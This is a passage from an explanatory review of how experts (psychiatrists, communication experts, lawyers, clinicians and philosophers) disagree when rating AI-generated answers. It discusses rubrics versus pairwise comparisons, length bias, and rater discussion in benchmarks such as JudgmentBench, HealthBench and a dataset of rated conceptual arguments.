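The invented reply's average score for boundaries is close to 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive. That description doesn't fit this reply, because it has no disclaimer and none of the psychiatrists thinks it is too directive.

Averaging can also hide strong preferences. Suppose a second version adds "I'm an AI, not a professional" but drops the advice to see a doctor. A gives it 2 for boundaries and C gives it 4. Both versions then average 3 between A and C, even though A clearly prefers the first and C the second. A model trained on those averages would learn that the two versions are equally good, which neither psychiatrist believes.

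Averages are still useful for finding replies that satisfy everyone. A third version with both the disclaimer and the advice might get 4 from both A and C, and it would then have the highest average. But when the outlooks conflict, for example if repeated disclaimers strike B as cold, the developer has to decide which mistake is worse. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation.

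Each psychiatrist's influence on the result depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a fixed panel rates every reply, a steady difference in strictness doesn't affect the ranking. C gave a 2 for boundaries so often that about 85% of all possible pairs of replies would be ties for C, so C's strict standard would have little effect on the ranking. But if the developer sets a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, C alone would fail at least 92% of the replies and A would pass them all. If different psychiatrists rate different replies, a reply could score nearly two points lower just because C rated it.

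Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their outlook before they start rating, and keeping each score linked to that description. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, where it may be unclear whether a user is in danger or just curious about coping strategies. They also suggest treating strong disagreement between experts as a sign that a reply needs human review or that the system should be more cautious.

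### Other explanations for the disagreement

The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each outlook is. Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof, meaning it shows such disagreement can happen among qualified experts. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, the study also can't separate the effect of an outlook from other differences between the three people. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may partly have been justifying scores they had already given.

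Larger groups of clinicians disagree too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the replies desirable and 0.19 if each called 80% desirable.

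The ICC can also be low because the replies are similar in quality. Suppose rater differences and random error together contribute a variance of 0.6. If differences between replies contribute 0.9, the ICC is 0.9/1.5 = 0.60. If they contribute only 0.1, it falls to 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, although the raters disagree no more than before. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* describes this effect in ratings of life with cognitive impairment. The ICC fell as the impairment became more severe because the ratings varied less, not because people agreed less.

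A narrow range of quality could explain much of the result for the harm factors, where most averages were above 4 and few replies may have been dangerous. The researchers varied the severity of the users' problems, but capable models may have handled severe and mild cases about equally well. Adding some deliberately bad replies would show whether the psychiatrists could agree on those. But a narrow range can't explain the gap on boundaries, because psychiatrists applying the same standard to about equally good replies should have given similar scores, not averages of 3.82 and 2.13.

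The rubric is a more serious problem for the boundaries result. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply with no disclaimer that sensibly recommends a doctor fits neither description. Rater A looked mainly at the recommendation and Rater C at the disclaimer, so A could give such a reply a 4 and C could give it a 2, each applying a different part of the rubric.

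Much of this disagreement would probably disappear if raters answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C would presumably agree on the first answer and often on the second. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer could see that disagreement and settle it openly.

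VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, provides some evidence that better instructions help clinicians agree. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had 15 clinicians use an early version of the rubric to rate simulated conversations. Clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time, which the researchers attributed to limited training and unclear rating options. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later validation with a more structured form, reported chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians. The two studies used different measures, and other things may have changed besides the form. But the later result shows that clinicians can agree well about suicide risk, which was among the most disputed topics in Jafari and colleagues' study.

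Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would have solved their problem. They argue that long discussions might produce conformity rather than better judgement, and that resolving a dispute assumes there is a right answer. As B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their best evidence is C's interview, because C described a deliberate rule about disclaimers rather than confusion about the rubric. The evidence is much weaker for factors such as correctness and relevance, where the gaps were smaller and nobody described a comparable rule.

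The psychiatrists also rated single replies without knowing the user's history, age or support at home. B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people and therefore disagree about the same reply. A short patient history might resolve that kind of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined a similar problem in a medical test for AI. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these explained only about 3% of the total variation, so adding a history probably wouldn't fix most of the disagreement.

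### Experts, crowdworkers and models judging empathy

Experts have agreed more closely on some related questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of three communication experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on 200 conversations from four datasets. In each conversation, one person shares a problem and another offers support. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as how much the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

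The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa. They compared the experts with one another, then compared the experts' median score with the crowdworkers' average and with scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What raters judged | Experts with one another | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
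| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Staying relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Being easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median across all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini came closest to the experts' own level of agreement, and it was closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were on 18 of the 21 questions. The exceptions were warmth, relevance and ease of understanding. Gemini did especially well on behavior visible in the text, such as asking questions or giving advice.

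The medians of 0.60 and 0.58 don't show that Gemini matched the experts better than they matched one another, because the researchers compared Gemini with the median of three experts, which is less affected by one person's odd score than a comparison between two individuals is. Gemini was poor at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions, although the experts agreed moderately well on this. A developer who relied on Gemini's overall result could miss this weakness, which is serious in a mental health chatbot.

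Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter answered a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's problem as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers each interpreted it differently, and one thought it validated the person's emotions.

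The experts may not be the right standard for every purpose, though. On six questions from one dataset, crowdworkers agreed more closely with the people who had received the support (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may both have rated generously out of politeness. Still, a developer who wants to know whether users feel understood should ask users as well as experts.

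The communication experts agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did, probably in part because they had all co-authored the study and one had trained with another. Another likely reason is that the researchers deliberately included conversations that crowdworkers had scored high and low in three of the datasets, which widens the range of quality and tends to raise agreement. The communication experts received only a brief overview of each task, so extra training can't explain the difference.

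The questions probably affected agreement too. Many of the communication experts' questions were about what a supporter did, while the psychiatrists had to judge whether a reply was appropriate. The communication experts also agreed less when a question left more to interpretation. Their median kappa was only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings.

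### Standards that change over time

An expert's own standard may also change. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals generated from patents. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell by one point each. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%.

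Even so, the result shows why repeated ratings matter. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each reply once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time. Random changes of a point could explain some of the disagreement on individual replies, but they can't plausibly explain a gap of 1.69 points in averages over 360 replies.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether experts' descriptions of their standards helped a model imitate their scores. They made small, targeted changes to a language model using each expert's background and a few scored examples. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, though usually by less than five percentage points. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or they may have described their criteria inaccurately because they did so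 in a questionnaire after scoring. The only model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, is fairly small and may also have made poor use of the descriptions.

This is a reason to test Jafari and colleagues' proposal before relying on it. A developer could ask psychiatrists to state their outlooks, then have someone else use those statements to predict their scores on new replies. A few weeks later, the developer could have the psychiatrists score some of the same replies again, without telling them which are repeats, to see how well each psychiatrist's earlier scores predict the later ones. If the earlier scores predict the later ones well but the stated outlook predicts new scores poorly, the psychiatrist has a stable standard that the statement doesn't capture.

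## Lawyers using rubrics and side-by-side comparisons

The psychiatrists often disagreed about what score a reply deserved, but they might have found it easier to say which of two replies was better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers use both methods to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, collecting 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. The preferences matched the researchers' intended ranking much better than the rubric scores did, but a follow-up test suggests that much of this success depended on the answers' length.

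### Three levels of quality

The researchers needed a standard that didn't depend on either method. If they had treated either method's results as correct, that method would have won automatically. Agreement between lawyers wouldn't work as the standard, because they might agree on something superficial. Court results wouldn't work either, because a good brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.

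They therefore tried to build the differences in quality into the answers. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to write questions for potential jurors, and another is to write a memo on employees' shares in a merger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three levels. The prompts were identical except for a profile of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. Each profile set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

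An attorney with over 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 chose the "excellent" answer over the "good" one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the "good" answer over the "intermediate" one in 67. The intended order may therefore be wrong for many pairs, so a lawyer who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily mistaken.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven volunteered through two large law firms, and Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited and paid the other 40. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against Harvey's rubric or compared each of the three possible pairs. Ties weren't allowed in the comparisons. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task.

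| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "good" ranked above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

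With rubrics, a single lawyer's judgement matched the intended order if the lawyer gave the higher-level answer a higher score. A tie counted as half a match.

The rank correlation for a task is 1 if all three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random rankings would average 0. If 25 of the 30 tasks had a perfect ranking and the other five had one swap between neighbours, the mean would be 0.92, close to the result for comparisons.

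### How a majority corrects individual errors

Comparisons produced a nearly perfect ranking even though a third of them contradicted the intended order. The ranking combined about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task. If each judgement is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. In the actual rankings, the three pairs of levels were in the intended order 91% of the time on average.

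The same calculation gives 64% for a majority of judgements that are each right 54.2% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between single judgements therefore becomes a gap of about 29 points between majorities, which helps explain why the methods look so far apart. This is only a rough guide, because rubric rankings combine average scores rather than votes.

In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang points out that even judges who are right 51% of the time will produce a perfect ranking if there are enough of them. Matching the 93% above with such judges would take more than 5,000 independent judgements per pair. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that one lawyer's choice can be trusted.

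If most lawyers prefer the worse answer on some task, adding lawyers makes the wrong result more certain. Also, the 17 lawyers typically compared different pairs of documents, because there were 50 versions at each level. The method ranked the levels, much as a benchmark ranks AI systems.

### Reversing the longer and shorter answers

"Excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones, and someone who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers clearly didn't follow that rule, but length could still have influenced them.

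To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each "excellent" answer but had the model rewrite the "intermediate" one so that it was longer than the "excellent" one by roughly as much as it had been shorter. If the "excellent" answer had 1,500 words and the "intermediate" one 800, the target was 2 × 1,500 − 800 = 2,200 words.

| Pair | Number | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
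|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" and "intermediate" | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| "Excellent" and "good" | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers estimated the effect of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. Then

first result = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

second result = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

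This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. With length balanced, lawyers would choose the "excellent" answer about 57% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 51% to 63%). A majority of 17 such judgements would be right only 72% of the time.

That 57% is only about 3 percentage points above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed and the follow-up left out pairs of "good" and "intermediate" answers. But the advantage of comparisons over rubrics may be much smaller than the main results suggest.

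A preference for longer answers can be reasonable rather than biased, since a longer memo may cover more of the client's problem. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers with useful analysis or worsened them with padding. A control group of rewritten answers at the original length would have shown how much rewriting alone changes the verdicts.

The speed of the comparisons is another reason to suspect a shortcut. One answer was typically about 600 words longer than the other, and most people can't read even those extra words in 1.92 minutes. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything anew each time, but many probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from habits such as favoring longer answers.

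Other studies have found that people often choose longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues report that raters judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time, the highest share for any language in their study. A longer answer may well be more relevant, but the preference is harder to justify when people see no difference between the two answers. In the same study, when people called a pair a tie and the LLM judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

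Position is a less likely explanation for the lawyers' choices. In the follow-up, the researchers randomised the order of the two answers. For the main study, they report randomising the order of the three judgements within each task, but don't say how they chose which answer went on the left. If the better answer had always been on the left, a bias as small as the one among No More Marking's judges would have added only about one percentage point.

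### Did experience matter?

Comparisons matched the intended order more often than rubrics at every level of experience, but the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparisons that matched | Rubric judgements that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
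| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in 56% of comparisons, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. When someone at the talk asked about seniority, Yang suggested that the pattern came from the rank correlation, which depends on how many judgements each lawyer made. That can't explain the difference in the table, which uses single judgements.

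Senior lawyers' lower scores don't show that they are worse judges. The intended order was almost the same as the order of length, so lawyers who cared less about length would have scored lower. Senior lawyers may also prefer a short memo that gets to the point. With only seven people in the most experienced group, a few unusual lawyers could have produced much of the difference. Comparing how lawyers with different levels of experience responded to the reversed lengths would help separate these explanations.

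### Were the rubrics at fault?

All the rubrics came from Harvey, so the poor results may reflect those rubrics rather than rubrics in general. Each had between 2 and 26 criteria. According to Snorkel AI, the rubric for one task about a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial) gives points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. An answer can include all those phrases and still analyse them badly.

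The criteria usually did not distinguish between the quality levels. An "excellent" answer and an "intermediate" one earned the same points on a given positive criterion about 75% of the time. The "excellent" one earned more 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Most of the criteria Yang and colleagues examined were about completeness, while the prompts also varied qualities such as nuance and judgement.

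Deductions for errors caused another problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. On average, "excellent" answers earned more points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 versus 9.4) but also had more deducted (3.0 versus 1.9), so their net score was lower (7.3 versus 7.5). Longer answers may have given the model more places to find faults. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The lawyers' result improved only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain most of their difficulty.

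*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. One memo might spot a tax problem that another misses but explain the merger less clearly. To address this, Yang and colleagues generated answers with mixed profiles, such as high precision with low completeness. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric judgements. This suggests the advantage of comparisons isn't limited to uniform profiles, but lawyers didn't judge these answers, and GPT-5.4 may not weigh mixed strengths as they would.

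### Better doesn't mean good enough

A comparison always produces a winner, even if both answers would harm the client. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in medicine in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem.

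The model that clinicians preferred most received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-place model. A model can therefore rank high and still have a high failure rate. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so the difference doesn't prove that the top model was more dangerous.

In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored lower on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time. In another 42%, the two answers had the same harmlessness score. Elhassan and colleagues count these ties among the votes that carry no positive safety signal, but choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is reasonable. The danger is that the ranking doesn't distinguish this from a choice between two equally unsafe answers.

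Developers can partly solve this by adding a fixed reference to the comparisons. A law firm could include a memo that its partners consider barely good enough to send to a client and count how often each AI system's memos beat it. This gives the ranking a pass mark, but it still doesn't identify the mistake in a memo that fails.

### Why HealthBench uses rubrics

Rubrics can identify such mistakes, which is one reason OpenAI used them for HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties. Doctors wrote specific criteria for each conversation, and each criterion adds or subtracts points.

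In an invented example, a user describes a sudden headache, the worst of their life, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care | +10 | Not met | Not met |
| Asks about weakness, confusion or a stiff neck | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests that it is probably a migraine | −6 | Met | Not met |
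| Total | | −6 | 4 |

A doctor comparing the answers would probably choose B. The rubric also gives B a higher score, but it shows that B left out the most important advice.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which used HealthBench to evaluate a medical assistant, argues that explicit criteria make judgements more transparent and reproducible. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, praised the use of physician-written criteria and found the breakdown of errors by theme informative.

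Rubrics also let developers reuse expert work. Once doctors have written the criteria, a model can apply them to thousands of new answers. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 for this, and The Decoder reports that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, cites a test in which LLM judges' accuracy improved by about 27% when expert-written criteria replaced model-written ones.

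HealthBench's rubrics probably suit their purpose better than Harvey's suited the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Doctors can often name in advance something that a safe answer must include, such as advice to call an ambulance, while lawyers may find it harder to list everything that makes an argument persuasive. But rubrics can still favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, therefore adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

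## Experts rating philosophical critiques before and after discussion

The psychiatrists practised together before rating, but nobody asked them to discuss their disagreements afterwards and score the replies again. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked six people to do this after rating objections to philosophical arguments. Seven to eight hours of meetings brought their scores much closer together. It is harder to tell whether the scores also became more accurate, because the researchers compared them with the raters' own final average.

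The dataset is meant to measure how well language models reason about questions that no proof or experiment can settle. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory (the study of rational choice), AI safety and politics. Each position is a claim or an argument, and each critique is an attempt to refute one. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper, who does research on such questions, rated 946 of the 951. Five other people added 512 ratings in total, so at least 439 critiques have only Cooper's rating.

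### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers have no agreed way to prove or refute utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can still judge an argument about it, especially if they know what the other side has already said. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it has problems if the universe could contain infinite happiness. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with the problem, but almost irrelevant if she was only talking about a finite world. Someone can accept this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

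As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. Their raters also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion.

The distinction is sometimes hard to maintain. If a position depends on the existence of God and a critique denies it, a rater can hardly score the critique without taking a side. Another position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the idea that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find this intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the raters didn't always agree on how much such objections should count against a critique.

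### Seven scores for one critique

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought", and another is that the hidden "ought" is in premise 2. Caspar Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table lists their scores in that order.

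| Dimension | What it measures | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
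| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise only reports a belief, which Aunt Dahlia could hold whether or not Bertie has any such duty. The critique still gets full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if a factual premise did contain a moral claim. The moral claim is in premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

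Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality measures how much it refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who fully believed the position should now be 75% confident in it. The rater starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score.

The raters didn't follow the rubric perfectly even here. The rubric requires a critique with zero correctness to have zero strength, but Nguyen gave the critique of premise 1 a 0 for correctness and 0.10 for strength. Claude Opus 4 made a much larger mistake by giving that critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, on the grounds that the premise introduces hidden moral content through the belief it describes.

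### How the test worked

For the rating test, the researchers picked 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated them all, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. None of them saw the others' scores at this stage. They then discussed their disagreements in two meetings and in writing, and updated their ratings. They were instructed to change a score only because of a point about the position or critique, not just because other people disagreed.

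Cooper and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of ratings as a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The difference in the overall score makes up half of the distance, and a weighted average of the differences in the other scores makes up the other half. In that average, the product of strength and centrality has a weight of 4, correctness and clarity have 2 each, and dead weight and single issue have 1 each. If the human rating used as the standard puts clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other scores mean little when the rater can't understand the critique.

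The measure multiplies strength by centrality because raters often divide the same judgement differently between the two. For example, one critique argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think strategically. Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while Finnveden rated them 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.335 and 0.320, so the two raters almost agreed about how much damage the critique does.

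| Ratings | Distance from the final average, all 52 critiques | Distance from the final average, the 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' first scores | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters' scores after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| Cooper's first scores | 0.123 | – |
| Cooper's scores after double-checking, before discussion | 0.077 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

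Across all 52 critiques, every rater's first scores were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. But on the 23 critiques that everyone rated, GPT-5 was about as far from the average as the furthest rater. With so few critiques, the margin of error for individual raters was as high as 0.073, so this comparison is too uncertain to show that GPT-5 matched even one rater.

### A second look

Cooper's own revisions came before the discussion and before seeing anyone else's scores, so they can't have come from deferring to the group. These revisions moved Cooper from 0.123 to 0.077. Every rater ended up between 0.058 and 0.069, so the revisions account for roughly 70% to 85% of Cooper's total movement towards the final average.

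Double-checking may not explain all of the improvement. Cooper could also see scores from the best LLM judges, although these seemed to help very little. Many of Cooper's first ratings used earlier versions of the rubric, so part of the improvement may have come from applying the current one. And if the others found Cooper's more carefully considered scores persuasive during the meetings, the final average would have moved towards those scores.

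Still, a second look takes much less time than a meeting. The meetings took everyone present about nine minutes per critique, so discussing all 951 critiques would take each rater about 137 hours. For the rest of the dataset, the researchers discussed only large disagreements. This saves time but misses any error that the raters share, and it can't help with critiques that only one person rated.

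### What the raters disagreed about

Most large disagreements in the test came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different ideas of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Others were about whether an argument was right. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and the raters usually resolved these easily.

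Vague critiques by language models were especially hard to rate. Some came close to a good objection, and a rater who already had that objection in mind could easily read it into the text. In other cases, a model made a correct point and then gave an example suggesting that it hadn't understood the point. The raters had to decide how much credit to give a point that seemed to be right by accident.

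Raters also disagreed about what was "priced in", meaning so obvious that anyone who held the position must already have considered it. For example, if someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, replying that policies can have disadvantages adds nothing. It is harder to say whether a more specific reply is equally obvious.

In the vast majority of cases that started with a large disagreement, any two raters' scores differed by at most 0.3 after discussion. Three disagreements remained large.

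- In one, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another was about a position claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. It finds it odd to call only the first person free to walk. The raters disagreed about how convincing this comparison is. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.
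- The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already priced this in.

On the distance measure, Cooper and Oesterheld are 0.225 apart on the housing critique and 0.396 apart on the freedom critique. A typical final distance of 0.06 is small by comparison.

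Cooper and colleagues found strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to set precisely, and raters who differed by less than 0.3 in this range sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. When discussion closes such a gap, the raters have probably compromised rather than corrected a mistake.

### Closer to each other or closer to the truth?

The final average is a risky standard for judging the discussion because the discussion helped to produce it. Suppose a critique deserves 0.2 and four raters first give it 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they all settle on 0.4, their average distance from the final average falls from 0.2 to zero. But the group's average was 0.4 both before and after the discussion, which is 0.2 too high.

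Each rater's final scores are also part of the average they are compared with. With four raters, the distance from the average of the other three is a third larger than from the average of all four, so the final distances of 0.058 to 0.069 would become roughly 0.08 to 0.09. The raters would still be much closer to the average than GPT-5, whose scores were not included in it, but the published figures make the gap look somewhat wider than it is.

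Another comparison uses Cooper's first ratings instead of the final average. On 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Kastner's and Nguyen's ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, differing by 0.159 and 0.151. This is better evidence that the human raters shared a standard before any meeting, but it doesn't show whether that standard was right.

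Other research suggests that groups can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, though the task was easy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students estimate facts about Switzerland several times. When students saw one another's estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective answer did not become more accurate.

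People in these experiments saw answers without reasons, but groups can do much better when they argue. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them discuss some in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers.

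In the logic puzzle, one student can demonstrate the answer to the others. Some critiques are similar, since a rater can show that premise 1 only reports a belief. Discussion probably improved scores where someone had missed a sentence, misread a claim or miscounted errors, and Cooper and colleagues report many such cases. It is less likely to have improved scores where raters disagreed about an intuition, because nobody can demonstrate how compelling the comparison between the two people without legs should be.

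The researchers took sensible precautions against conformity. Raters first scored the critiques independently and were told not to defer. The dataset keeps the scores from before and after discussion and, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, explanations of the ratings. The three lasting disagreements show that raters were willing to stand by their ratings. But telling raters not to defer can't stop them from finding an argument more convincing because a respected colleague made it.

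Cooper and colleagues don't report how far the group's average rating moved after discussion. If it barely changed, averaging the blind ratings would have given nearly the same scores without the meetings. If it moved a lot, a new panel could help show whether it moved in the right direction. Philosophers who hadn't taken part would rate the same 52 critiques blind, and the researchers would check whether the new panel's average was closer to the first panel's average before or after discussion.

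### Shared background and shared order

A fresh panel would also help because the existing raters have a lot in common. Four of the six co-wrote the paper, and they also wrote the rubric and some of the critiques. Except in some early ratings, the raters could not see who had written a critique, but they admit that a language model's style was often obvious. Long critiques by the researchers were nearly always strong, and critiques by models were disproportionately weak. A rater who recognised the source could therefore guess the likely score, and raters who made the same guess would agree. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

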